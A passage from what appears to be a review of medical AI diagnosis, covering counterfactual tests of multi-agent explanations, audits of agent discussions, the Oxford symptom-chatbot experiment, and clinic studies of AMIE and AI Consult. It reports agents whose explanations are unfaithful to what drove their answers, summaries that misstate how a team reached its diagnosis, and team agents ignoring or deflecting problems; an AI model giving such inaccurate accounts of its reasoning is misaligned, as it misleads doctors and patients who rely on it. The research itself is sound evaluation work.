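One agent lists three possible diagnoses, and each specialist agent picks out the findings that support each of them. It then edits only those findings. It can turn a positive finding into a negative one, delete it, replace it, make it milder or more severe, or occasionally add a new one. A program discards edits that alter the rest of the case too much. The agent diagnoses the edited case, and the program calculates the "counterfactual probability gap":

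gap = |P(d given the original case) − P(e given the edited case)|

Here d is the original diagnosis and e is the agent's diagnosis of the edited case, which may be the same disease or a different one. These are invented figures for the man with high ferritin:

| Version of the record | Diagnosis | Probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | haemochromatosis | 0.90 | |
| Ferritin changed to normal | haemochromatosis | 0.88 | 0.02 |
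| Clinic's name deleted | type 2 diabetes and osteoarthritis | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The ferritin row exposes the discussion as unfaithful. The agents presented the result as important evidence, but it hardly affected their confidence.

The last row shows a flaw in the formula. Deleting the clinic's name changed the diagnosis completely, yet the gap is only 0.05 because the agents were about as sure of the new answer as of the old one. You and colleagues partly correct for this by also scoring how much the two diagnoses differ in meaning. It would be simpler to compare the probability of haemochromatosis in both versions. If it fell from 0.90 to 0.10, the gap would be 0.80.

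A bigger obstacle to catching this kind of error is that the agents edit the findings they themselves consider relevant, and no agent would list a clinic's letterhead as evidence of haemochromatosis. The method could show that ferritin mattered less than the agents claimed, but it probably wouldn't reveal what mattered instead.

In a real case from the study, a 50-year-old man had fluid in his lungs after a brain haemorrhage. The right diagnosis was neurogenic pulmonary oedema, in which a brain injury causes the fluid. Deleting the mention of his pink, frothy secretions and crackling lung sounds produced a gap of 0.434, and the agents concluded that these findings were important evidence for the diagnosis. But both are signs of fluid in the lungs whatever its cause, so these findings couldn't rule out the main alternative, acute respiratory distress syndrome.

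A neurosurgeon agent argued that the haemorrhage explained the fluid, and a lung specialist agent came to agree. A radiologist agent still favoured the alternative, giving it a probability of 0.986, while the neurosurgeon agent gave the right answer 0.996. A judge agent chose the right answer, citing both the edits and the haemorrhage. None of the edits quoted in the published example removes the haemorrhage, although removing it would have been the most useful test of whether it explained the fluid.

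Across three sets of cases, You and colleagues looked at edits that left the diagnosis unchanged. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, 79% to 90% of these edits lowered the probability of that diagnosis. This suggests that the chosen findings usually affected the answer. A comparison with edits to unimportant findings would make the evidence stronger, because almost any change to a case might lower a model's confidence a little.

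Editing a finding can leave the answer unchanged even when the finding matters. If either of two blood tests would be enough for a diagnosis, a tester has to delete both to see that the diagnosis depends on them. The edits also measure how a single specialist agent responds, whereas the team's answer comes from a discussion and sometimes from a judge. To test the final explanation, a tester would have to run the whole team again on each edited case.

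The method also needs a model's internal probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Running each version several times and counting the answers could work instead, but would cost more.

The edits tested the answers, and the agents discussed the results. In an ablation on 30 cases, the Llama team got 13 right with the edits and 7 without them. The sample is small, but the result suggests that testing evidence gives agents something useful to discuss.

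### Audits of the agents' discussions

A final summary can also misrepresent the discussion that led to it. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* looked for this and other failures in 14,400 discussions from six medical systems. The tasks were questions about medical texts and images. A language model acted as the auditor and read each step without interfering. This is how often it found some of the failures:

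| Failure | Share of discussions |
|---|---|
| An agent repeated its initial view instead of re-examining the case | 98.4% |
| The team relied on an agent's role instead of checking the evidence | 28.8% |
| An agent introduced an observation that the case did not support | 16.6% |
| Conflicting claims remained unresolved | 9.3% |
| The final step ignored contradictions in the reasoning | 5.5% |
| The team dropped a correct minority view | 5.1% |

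The 98.4% figure is less alarming than it looks, because a discussion counts if an agent did this even once, and repeating a correct view does no harm. Still, it means a doctor shouldn't treat a second agent's agreement as a second opinion.

The figure for lost minority views, on the other hand, probably understates the problem, because it includes discussions in which every agent was right or every agent was wrong, so there was no correct minority to lose. In the second and third rounds, which teams reach only if they haven't settled the case, the rate was 17% to 19% at each summary or decision. In one example, a radiologist agent correctly identified enlarged fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain. Two other agents described them as normal, and the summary gave the majority view.

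Agents that agree on an answer may still disagree about the reasons for it. In another case, three specialist agents chose the same option using incompatible rules for judging how far a cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The summarising agent described this as a difference in terminology. A doctor who read only the summary would not have known that at least two of the three must have used the wrong rule.

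In a discussion of a pelvic scan, two specialist agents kept to the same answer, but the summarising agent adopted the answer of the agent labelled "Radiology". When a summarising agent relies on a role in this way but gives a medical argument for its choice, the summary doesn't faithfully explain how the team reached its diagnosis.

Three medical experts reviewed 200 of the auditor's findings of failure and 200 of its findings of no failure. By majority view, 48 of the reported failures were false alarms, and the auditor had missed only six real failures among the other 200. The loss of a correct minority view is rare, so even a low rate of misses could offset the false alarms, which makes the 5.1% a rough estimate. The audit did not cover systems that search for information or use other tools, so its results don't apply directly to DeepRare.

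Less careful checking also occurs outside medicine. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that, on software and consulting tasks, agents in teams checked less than single agents and more often ignored or deflected problems.

Showing doctors the agents' separate opinions and votes beside the summary would make the discussion easier to check. A doctor could then see that the radiologist agent had disagreed, and look at the scan. But even an agent's original opinion might leave out what led the agent to it.

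### What doctors did with the explanations

You et al. had two physicians, apparently both co-authors, compare 12 pairs of explanations, each with one from the team and one from a single model that reasoned step by step. The team's explanation gave the physicians more confidence in the diagnostic process in 67% of their judgements, and the single model's did in 17%. The physicians also found factual errors in 37.5% of their assessments of the team's explanations, and found them more often in the single model's.

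The pairs were selected so that both systems had reached the wrong diagnosis in half of them. The two physicians made 24 judgements and preferred the team's explanation in 16. Only 12 judgements concerned correct diagnoses, so in at least four the physicians had more confidence in the team's reasoning for a wrong diagnosis. These preferences weren't necessarily mistaken, because one wrong diagnosis can rest on better reasoning than another, but they show that greater trust in an explanation doesn't mean the diagnosis is right.

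The physicians in these studies graded explanations but did not use them to treat anyone. The specialists who assessed DeepRare checked its references, and its clinical impact "remains to be proven", according to BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026). No patients took part in these evaluations, so the studies can't show whether a patient would understand the agents' discussion, or accept a test or treatment because of it.

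Researchers could measure the effect of the discussion by showing some doctors only the team's diagnosis and others the diagnosis with the discussion, including cases in which the team was wrong. If the discussion helps doctors check the diagnosis, those who read it should reject more of the wrong diagnoses. If it only makes the diagnosis more persuasive, they will accept more of both the right and the wrong diagnoses.

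## Members of the public using a chatbot for their symptoms

In a randomised experiment led from the University of Oxford, people who used a chatbot to assess symptoms were worse at naming a possible cause than people who used a search engine or another method they would normally use. When the same models were given the full case directly, they named a possible cause almost every time. Each chatbot was a single model, so the experiment doesn't test teams of models. It does show roughly where correct answers get lost between a model and its user, and a team of agents could probably recover only some of them.

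### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They released a preprint in 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in February 2026.

Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a severe headache at the cinema with friends. The underlying conditions ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The scenarios included details that didn't matter, such as the patient's diet and past illnesses, so participants had to work out which facts to use.

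They were then asked to choose the level of care they needed from five options, ranging from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and to name all the medical conditions relevant to that decision. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four others, who didn't know the intended answers, had listed the conditions the patient might have, and naming any one of these counted as correct.

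Three groups had to consult a chatbot. One group's chatbot ran on GPT-4o, another's on Meta's Llama 3, and the third's on Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use any source, and most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models, 60 times per scenario.

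The control group's 47% in this table comes from The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Named a relevant condition** | | | | |
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | |
| Model talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | |
| Participant's final answer | up to 34.5% | up to 34.5% | up to 34.5% | 47% |
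| **Chose the right level of care** | | | | |
| Model given the whole scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | |
| Participant's final answer | up to 44.2% | up to 44.2% | up to 44.2% | about 43% |

The control group was better at naming conditions than each of the three chatbot groups, and the differences were statistically significant. All four groups were about equally good at judging the level of care needed, and all tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

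The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between the models and their users in identifying conditions. An answer needed only one matching condition to count as correct, so longer lists had a better chance, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. A model told to name every relevant condition may well have listed more. The comparison on level of care is fairer because each scenario had only one right answer, and the gap is much smaller. The models alone averaged 56.3%, while the people using them reached at most 44.2%. For Llama 3, the difference was not statistically significant.

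The level of care also matters more to the patient than the name of the condition. A man with bleeding around his brain needs to get to hospital, whether or not he knows what is wrong. But the models often recommended the wrong level of care even when given the whole scenario, so a participant who passed on every detail and followed the advice would still often have sought the wrong care.

Newer models still have this problem. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that five newer models recommended the right level of care in 63.6% of answers when the question format was tightly constrained and 70.1% when it was more natural. The cases differed from those given to the Oxford models, so these scores don't measure progress since then. The difference between the two formats suggests that the Oxford models, which had to pick from fixed options,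 might have done a little better answering in their own words.

### Where the correct answers were lost

Averaged over the three models, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in 68.6% of the conversations, about 26 points lower than when the models read the scenarios themselves. The share of participants whose final answers included a relevant condition was at least another 34 points lower. The larger drop therefore came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, though this was partly because participants listed only a few conditions.

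To see what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those participants added symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model, and the other nine never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that might have pointed to the diagnosis.

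Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest other causes. One participant seems to have deliberately held back some details to check whether the chatbot's suggestions fitted them.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single unimportant term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model gave the participant part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number. But users could sometimes correct a model. When Llama 3 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, the participant steered it back to the correct conclusion.

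In the most worrying example, two participants described the headache scenario to GPT-4o in similar words. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of a subarachnoid haemorrhage. The first received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the second received advice to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but the first participant had left out an important fact. The advice to lie down was still unsafe, because the three symptoms both participants mentioned can also mean meningitis.

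Participants who did see a correct suggestion had to recognise it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. They had gone to the chatbot because they didn't know which condition was likely, so this isn't surprising. Two participants seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

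### Simulated users on the same task

The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. It received the scenario and both questions, talked to one of the three models, and then answered. They ran each combination of scenario and model ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of runs and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, both well above the rates for human participants. The simulated users' results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or none did.

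A simulation that scores too high could still be useful if it predicted which scenarios people would find hard. Bean and colleagues tested this by fitting a line to the human and simulated scores for each scenario. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario ten points easier for simulated users was also ten points easier for people. For the level of care, the slopes were 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. For conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores did not predict which scenarios people would struggle with. Each line was fitted to only ten scenarios, so the margins of error are wide.

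The simulated users' 57.3% is close to the 56.3% that the models scored when they read the scenarios directly. One likely reason is that a simulated user passes on most of its file and then accepts the answer, whereas people often did neither. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026), language models playing patients also differed from human actors. The models reproduced the medical content fairly well but used too few fillers and hesitations, and expressed emotion differently.

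In *VeriSim* (2026), making simulated patients less clear lowered the accuracy of the models playing the doctor by about 15 to 25 points. This imitates how information is lost between a patient and a chatbot, but the score is still based on the model's diagnosis, so it can't show whether a person would act on that diagnosis.

Scores on exam questions were also a poor predictor of how well people did with the models. The three models usually passed a set of licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), Adam Mahdi, one of the study's authors, argued that AI systems need tests with varied, real users, just as new drugs need clinical trials.

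### Chatbots that interview people with real symptoms

The Oxford participants were not ill; they earned £2.25 for acting out a script. A sick person might take more care over the answer or be too anxious to think clearly, and could answer follow-up questions that the script didn't cover. The Decoder adds that the researchers connected to the models directly, without the background instructions that shape a commercial chatbot's behaviour, and didn't test models that reason before answering. The three models they tested are now old.

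Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, tested chatbots on people with symptoms of their own. The researchers, most of them at Google, invited American users of the Fitbit health app, and 13,917 people completed at least one conversation between June 2025 and April 2026. The chatbots ran on Google's Gemini, and each participant got one of five sets of instructions at random:

- One set let the user lead the conversation, as in an ordinary chatbot.
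- Two had the model work through the standard questions of a medical history, such as when the symptom began and what makes it worse. One of these let it skip questions that didn't apply.
- Two let the model choose its own questions. One of these updated the list of diagnoses after every reply, and the other gave it only at the end.

The correct diagnosis was among the top five in 77.5% of cases with the standard questions and 72.1% when the model chose its own, a difference that chance could explain. All four interviewing versions did significantly better than the user-led version, with a reported average gain of 27.57%. If that gain is relative, the user-led version got roughly 59% right.

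This is good evidence that asking for missing details helps real people get a better list from a chatbot. The researchers removed conversations that held too little information for any diagnosis. These were probably more common when users led the conversation, so the true gain from interviewing is probably larger. The accuracy figures are less reliable, because the "correct" diagnosis was whatever the participant said a clinician had given them, and only 1,228 participants provided a usable one. Some already had their diagnosis when they used the chatbot, so they may have known which symptoms to mention.

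Three family doctors also checked 517 of the conversations. Doctors who wrote their own list of diagnoses from a transcript included the right one less often than the chatbot did. But they couldn't question or examine the person, so the comparison covers only part of a doctor's job.

*SymptomAI* scored the chatbot's list, not what users believed or did afterwards, so it does not replicate the Oxford experiment. Neither does *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), which tested a related chatbot that asks for missing context. Its 130 users found that chatbot more helpful than the ordinary model, but this doesn't show whether they made better decisions.

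Records from Symptomate, a public symptom checker, come closer to measuring decisions. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 completed assessments, each done by questionnaire or language-model chat. The records include the level of care the program recommended and what users said they would do next. They could show how often people intend to follow the advice, but not whether anyone went to the doctor. They also couldn't show whether the questionnaire or the chat works better, because users chose which one to use.

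### What a team of agents could change

One team of agents does address the gap between patient and model. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot built around 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. One agent picks the flowchart that fits the complaint, another interprets the user's replies to decide the next step, and a third turns that step into a plain question. *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the system picked the right flowchart in about 84% of more than 30,000 simulated conversations and followed the steps with over 99% accuracy. In the other 16% or so, it would have asked the wrong questions even if it followed the steps correctly. The Oxford results are a reason to doubt that real patients would do as well as the simulated ones.

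The Oxford experiment had no team of agents, so the rest of this section is inference from its figures.

A team could help most easily by reducing how much information is lost before it reaches the model. An agent with a checklist would have asked the participant with gallstones where the pain was. But in *SymptomAI* a single model with a fixed set of questions gathered information well, so a team may not be necessary. In MeDxAgent, described earlier, accuracy rose when the system was told to ask for age and sex first, and fell when the only addition was an agent that looked for missing evidence.

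Better questions might also improve users' final answers less than hoped. A relevant condition came up in 68.6% of the Oxford conversations, but at most 34.5% of participants named one, so users kept no more than about half of the correct suggestions. If an interviewing agent raised the first figure to 94.9%, the average for models that read the whole scenario, and users still kept half of the correct suggestions, about 48% of users would name a relevant condition. That is almost the same share as in the control group, which had no chatbot. The share might rise if the suggestions were clearer or more often right, but it would still depend heavily on what users do with them.

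A team could also make advice more consistent by voting, but as with diagnoses, this helps only if the model usually gets the answer right. Voting also can't supply a missing fact. The first headache message didn't mention that the pain had started suddenly, so five agents reading it would all lack that information.

Discussion among models could even make the user's choice harder. In some of Coburn and colleagues' tests, the team of models produced longer lists of possible diagnoses than a single model did. Longer lists are useful to a doctor but give a layperson more wrong answers to choose from. Adding an agent that turns the discussion into one recommended level of care, with a reason, would probably help users more than adding another diagnostician. The agent could also ask users what they plan to do and correct any misunderstanding. A single model with the right instructions could do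 the same.

Agents can't discuss a symptom that the user hasn't noticed or has decided to hide. They also can't make the user trust their advice, take time off work to see a doctor, or call an ambulance.

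## Conversational AI with patients in clinics

The Oxford participants acted out an illness and had no doctor to see afterwards. Two other groups have tested language models in working clinics, with patients who were actually ill and clinicians who stayed in charge. In Boston, Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) interviewed patients before their appointments, and its list of possible diagnoses usually included the right one. In Kenya, a tool built on an OpenAI model checked clinicians' notes during visits. The tool improved their decisions, but a randomised trial found no measurable improvement in their patients' health. Each tool relied on a single model, so these studies don't test teams of models.

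### One agent, five phases

Google's researchers first tested AMIE with trained patient actors. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), the actors consulted AMIE and a primary care physician by text chat, in random order, across 149 scenarios. The actors and a group of specialist physicians then rated both. The researchers caution against treating this as typical practice, since doctors rarely make a diagnosis by typing to someone they can't see.

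Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested the AI with patients instead of actors. The study took place at a large primary care practice belonging to Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital whose emergency records appear in several earlier sections. Many of the researchers work for Google.

The clinic version of AMIE was one agent. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro without any extra medical training, and its instructions changed as the conversation moved through five phases:

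1. It greets the patient and asks for basic details and the main complaint.
2. It takes a history, choosing each question according to the diseases it suspects and the facts it lacks.
3. It tries to separate the leading diagnoses, then summarises what it has understood so that the patient can correct it.
4. It presents possible diagnoses, with a warning that these are only suggestions to discuss with a doctor.
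5. It answers questions until the patient ends the chat.

Throughout, AMIE keeps a summary of the patient, a current differential, a list of missing information and a draft treatment plan. It does all of this in one reasoning loop, whereas MeDxAgent gives similar jobs to separate agents, such as a summariser and an agent that looks for missing evidence.

After 50 conversations, AMIE's replies had become too slow, so the researchers switched to the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality, but the results combine conversations from both models.

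### Who took part

The practice scheduled 1,452 urgent visits between April and November 2025, and 140 eligible patients agreed by phone to take part. Of these, 114 signed the consent form and started a conversation with AMIE, and 100 completed one. Technical problems, system failures and departures from the study's rules accounted for 12 of the other 14. The analysis covered the 98 patients who completed a conversation and then had their appointment. Of the two who didn't have theirs, one no longer had symptoms, and the other was outside Massachusetts, so the law didn't allow her video visit.

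The remaining two of the 14 had booked their visits for one problem but wanted to discuss another. One conversation turned out to be about a pregnancy and the other about mental health, both of which the study excluded. A simulated patient brings up a different problem like this only if someone writes it into the case file.

The entry rules selected patients who were easier to interview than the practice's usual ones. Staff had already judged that none needed emergency care. Each had a single complaint, spoke mainly English, used the practice's website and could type on a computer, because the study didn't allow phones. About half were under 50, whereas over half of the practice's urgent visits were by people over 60. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed longer conversations, because they typed slowly or had long lists of medicines. The researchers paid patients $25 for the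 conversation, then raised the payment to $50 when recruitment was slow.

### A doctor watching every conversation

Seven internists took turns supervising the conversations. One watched each conversation live through screen sharing, out of the patient's sight. The supervisor had to stop the chat if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, if AMIE badly upset the patient, if its advice could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the supervisor spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes. After the first ten patients, the team read every transcript before recruiting more.

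No supervisor had to stop a conversation, but the preprint describes three occasions when one added something. One supervisor asked about symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as a future one. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats.

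These additions matter more than the wrong date suggests, because in two of the three a doctor supplied missing information about emergencies. That kind of omission did the most damage in the Oxford headache scenario. The patients would probably have come to no harm without a supervisor, though nobody knows. But the study tested AMIE with a doctor who could step in, so it provides little evidence about AMIE alone.

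The study was also small. None of the 100 conversations was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The hospital's statement of 9 October 2026, carried by Targeted News Service, is headed "AI Chatbot Shows Promise for Safe, Effective Primary Care Support". "Shows promise" is fair, but a study of this size could easily miss a rare and serious error.

### How often the list contained the diagnosis

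Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who hadn't seen AMIE's output read the patient's record, including later tests and specialists' notes, and settled on a final diagnosis. Two of the three then compared it with AMIE's list, counting a match if the list included the exact diagnosis or something very close.

| Where the final diagnosis appeared | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First on AMIE's list | 55 of 98 | 56% |
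| In the first three | 73 of 98 | 75% |
| In the first seven | 88 of 98 | 90% |

This is a good result for an agent that had only a typed conversation before the visit, with no examination or test results. It also did well early in the conversation. Models in Rao and colleagues' study were poor at drawing up an early differential, but the two findings don't directly conflict, because the cases, marking and models all differed. Common complaints in an urgent clinic are probably also easier to guess from a few sentences than textbook cases.

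Unlike in a vignette study, the treating doctor could read AMIE's list before the visit, which weakens the 90% figure. Suppose a patient has a cough, and AMIE lists acute bronchitis first. The doctor reads the list, hears nothing worrying in the patient's chest and records acute bronchitis. The cough clears up by itself, and eight weeks later the reviewers find no reason to disagree. The case counts as a match for AMIE, although nobody has checked the diagnosis independently.

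This could have happened in many cases, because the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients was a clinician's judgement that no test had confirmed. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that an unconfirmed diagnosis is a weaker standard. AMIE tended to score higher for those 52 patients than for the 46 whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, but this may be because conditions that need no test are easier to recognise. Accuracy was also high in the tested group, so the doctors' exposure to the list can't account for most of the result.

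AMIE's uncertainty fell by a similar amount during the conversation whether its final list of diagnoses was right or wrong. The researchers measured this by having another model extract the probabilities that AMIE assigned to each diagnosis as it went along. A doctor therefore couldn't use AMIE's growing confidence to spot the ten patients whose diagnosis it had missed. A rule that ends the questioning at a certain level of confidence, as MeDxAgent's does, would be no better at spotting them.

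### AMIE's plans and the doctors' plans

Eight internists compared AMIE's differentials and treatment plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients, and three of them rated each case. To hide the source, the researchers cut both differentials to the same length and had Gemini rewrite the plans in one format. The raters guessed the source correctly 59% of the time, which was not clearly better than chance.

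The AI's and the clinicians' differentials did not differ significantly in quality, nor did their plans in appropriateness or safety. The clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. Instructions to weigh costs, like those given to Microsoft's panel, might close part of this gap.

With 98 patients, the study could have missed a modest difference between AMIE and the clinicians, so "no significant difference" doesn't mean they were equally good. The clinicians had the advantage of being able to examine the patient and read the full medical record. But the researchers took the clinicians' lists from their visit notes, and busy doctors don't write down every disease they consider. The clinicians could also have read AMIE's differential before forming their own, which would tend to make the two lists more alike. Asking each clinician for a list before showing them AMIE's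 would have made the comparison cleaner.

Only the raters saw AMIE's treatment plans, so they rated the safety of advice that neither the patients nor their clinicians had acted on.

### What patients and doctors thought

Patients' attitudes towards AI, measured with a standard questionnaire, improved after the conversation and were still better after the appointment. In interviews with 20 of the patients, many described AMIE as empathetic and easy to understand, and said it had helped them organise their thoughts before a short visit. They worried about privacy and doubted that it could manage complicated or dangerous problems. In the surveys, patients were less sure of its honesty and confidentiality than of its other qualities. They also rated the conversations a little less favourably than the doctors who read the transcripts did.

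The patients filled in the second questionnaire after the supervisor had talked to them and dealt with any errors, so reassurance from a human doctor may explain some of the improvement. A quarter of the patients had already used a chatbot for their own health, and people who distrust chatbots probably declined the invitation.

The clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. In 16, they said they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary. Of the other 44, they rated it helpful in 33, somewhat unhelpful in four and somewhat harmful in one. They thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 57% of these visits, but nobody measured whether the changes were for the better.

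In interviews, ten clinicians compared AMIE's notes to those of a third-year medical student. They said they spent less of the visit collecting facts and more of it checking them and discussing treatment. The supervisors saw a risk in this change, because a doctor who starts from AMIE's list may anchor on it. Ke and colleagues built a panel of agents to correct this mental shortcut. Anchoring could have done real harm to the ten patients whose diagnosis was missing from the list.

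### What a study without a control group can show

Brodeur and colleagues call their work a feasibility study. It shows that patients will type their symptoms to an AI before a visit, that most of those who start will finish, and that the practice can get the result to the doctor, though not always in time for the doctor to read it. The study also revealed problems that a simulation would not have found, such as trouble with logins and microphone permissions.

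The study can't show that AMIE improved anything, because every patient used it. AMIE may have made the visits calmer and better organised, or patients who volunteer for research may arrive well prepared anyway. The claim in the title of Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), rests mainly on what participants said in interviews. To test it, researchers would have to give AMIE to a random half of the patients and ask all of them about their visits.

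The study couldn't show that AMIE saves doctors' time either. A physician supervised each conversation from beginning to end, so the clinic used more doctors' time than it would have without AMIE.

### Versions of AMIE with several agents

Google has also built versions of AMIE that do count as teams. One, for managing a disease over several visits, splits the work between two agents. A dialogue agent talks to the patient, while a management agent works more slowly in the background, comparing the case with clinical guidelines and writing a plan for the dialogue agent to use. The work is split partly for speed, since a patient won't wait while a model reads hundreds of pages between replies.

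Another version separates collecting information from giving advice. One agent interviews the patient, another checks the draft replies and removes any individual diagnosis or advice, and a third writes up the case. The conversation ends once the agents have enough history. The differential and the plan then go to a physician, who decides what to tell the patient.

This could solve the staffing problem in the Boston study, because the physician reads a finished case instead of watching a whole conversation. But the physician learns of an emergency only on opening the file, whereas the Boston supervisors could step in immediately. Patients also don't get a list of possible diagnoses in the chat, as they did from AMIE in Boston, so a mistaken suggestion can't frighten or falsely reassure them before a doctor has seen it.

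Researchers tested both versions with patient actors. Brodeur and colleagues report that AMIE did at least as well as primary care physicians when managing a disease over several visits. The version with physician review did better than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians at taking histories and proposing diagnoses and plans to a supervising doctor. The clinicians, like AMIE, had to withhold their advice, which isn't how they normally work, so the test probably underestimates their performance.

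These comparisons were with clinicians, not with a single-agent AMIE, so they can't show that splitting the work among agents improved the system. There is still a case for the separate checking agent, whatever its effect on diagnostic accuracy, because its task is narrow and wrongly blocking a sentence does little harm. But if it runs on the same model as the interviewer, the two may miss the same kinds of disguised advice. A fair test would compare how much individual advice reached patients with the checker and with a single agent under the same rule.

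*AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) introduced a version that holds live video consultations, again in simulated settings. The published evidence from real patients still comes from the single text-based agent.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Many of its patients see a clinical officer, who works without direct supervision, much like a nurse practitioner. Penda and OpenAI built AI Consult to check these clinicians' work. It uses a language model to read the notes as the clinician types them and displays a warning if it finds a possible mistake. The clinician decides whether to act on the warning, and the patient never talks to AI Consult.

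NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes one warning from an AI tool. A clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow box prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would have missed it on any other day.

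The warning required a heart rate that was already in the notes and a reliable comparison with the normal range for a baby, but not a second model. The warning also gave Njeri a reason to collect new evidence with her stethoscope, which agents can't do by discussing a case among themselves.

#### Fewer errors in the first study

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics by clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians looked for errors in the records. The clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These reductions are relative, so if reviewers would otherwise have found a diagnostic error in 25 of every 100 visits, they would find one in 21 of every 100 with AI Consult.

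This study is much closer to everyday care than any of the benchmarks. The patients had ordinary complaints, and the tool had to work in a busy clinic. The study compared clinicians with and without the tool's help, which matters more to patients than how a doctor compares with a machine.

The reviewers judged the visits from the notes, however, and AI Consult comments on the notes as well as on the decisions. If two clinicians both ask a child's mother about breathing difficulties, but only the one with AI Consult is reminded to record her answer, a reviewer may wrongly mark the other as having failed to ask. The reduction in errors probably reflects both better care and better records, and we can't tell from the study how much each contributed. OpenAI employees also co-wrote the study.

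#### No clear change in patients' health

A later trial measured patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) covers 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the AI and 51 to work without it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026) calls the tool in this trial AI Consult 2.0 and treats it as separate from the system in the first study.

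The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which combined several bad outcomes, with each case confirmed by experts. According to epocrates, it occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the AI and 2.0% of the others, which was not a significant difference. Hospital admissions and deaths were also similar. Reviewers who didn't know which clinicians had used the AI still rated the AI users' notes as more complete, and their diagnoses and treatment plans as more appropriate.

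The tool seems to have been reasonably safe. Experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts to be safe and appropriate, and they linked no serious harm to the tool. Up to one in ten of these alerts was therefore wrong or unhelpful in some way, and the clinicians had to recognise those themselves.

The trial was too small to show that better diagnoses don't help patients. If the two groups were about the same size, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of nearly a fifth in treatment failures to a rise of more than a third. The true range is wider, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. A tool that prevented 16% of treatment failures, matching the fall in diagnostic errors in the first study, could have produced these figures by chance. A trial would need about 28,000 patients in each group to detect an effect of that size reliably.

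Most people who visit a primary care clinic also get better within two weeks, whatever diagnosis the clinician records, so a better diagnosis has few bad outcomes to prevent. A 14-day measure would miss most of the benefit of diagnosing a baby's heart defect, which might otherwise have caused serious illness months or years later.

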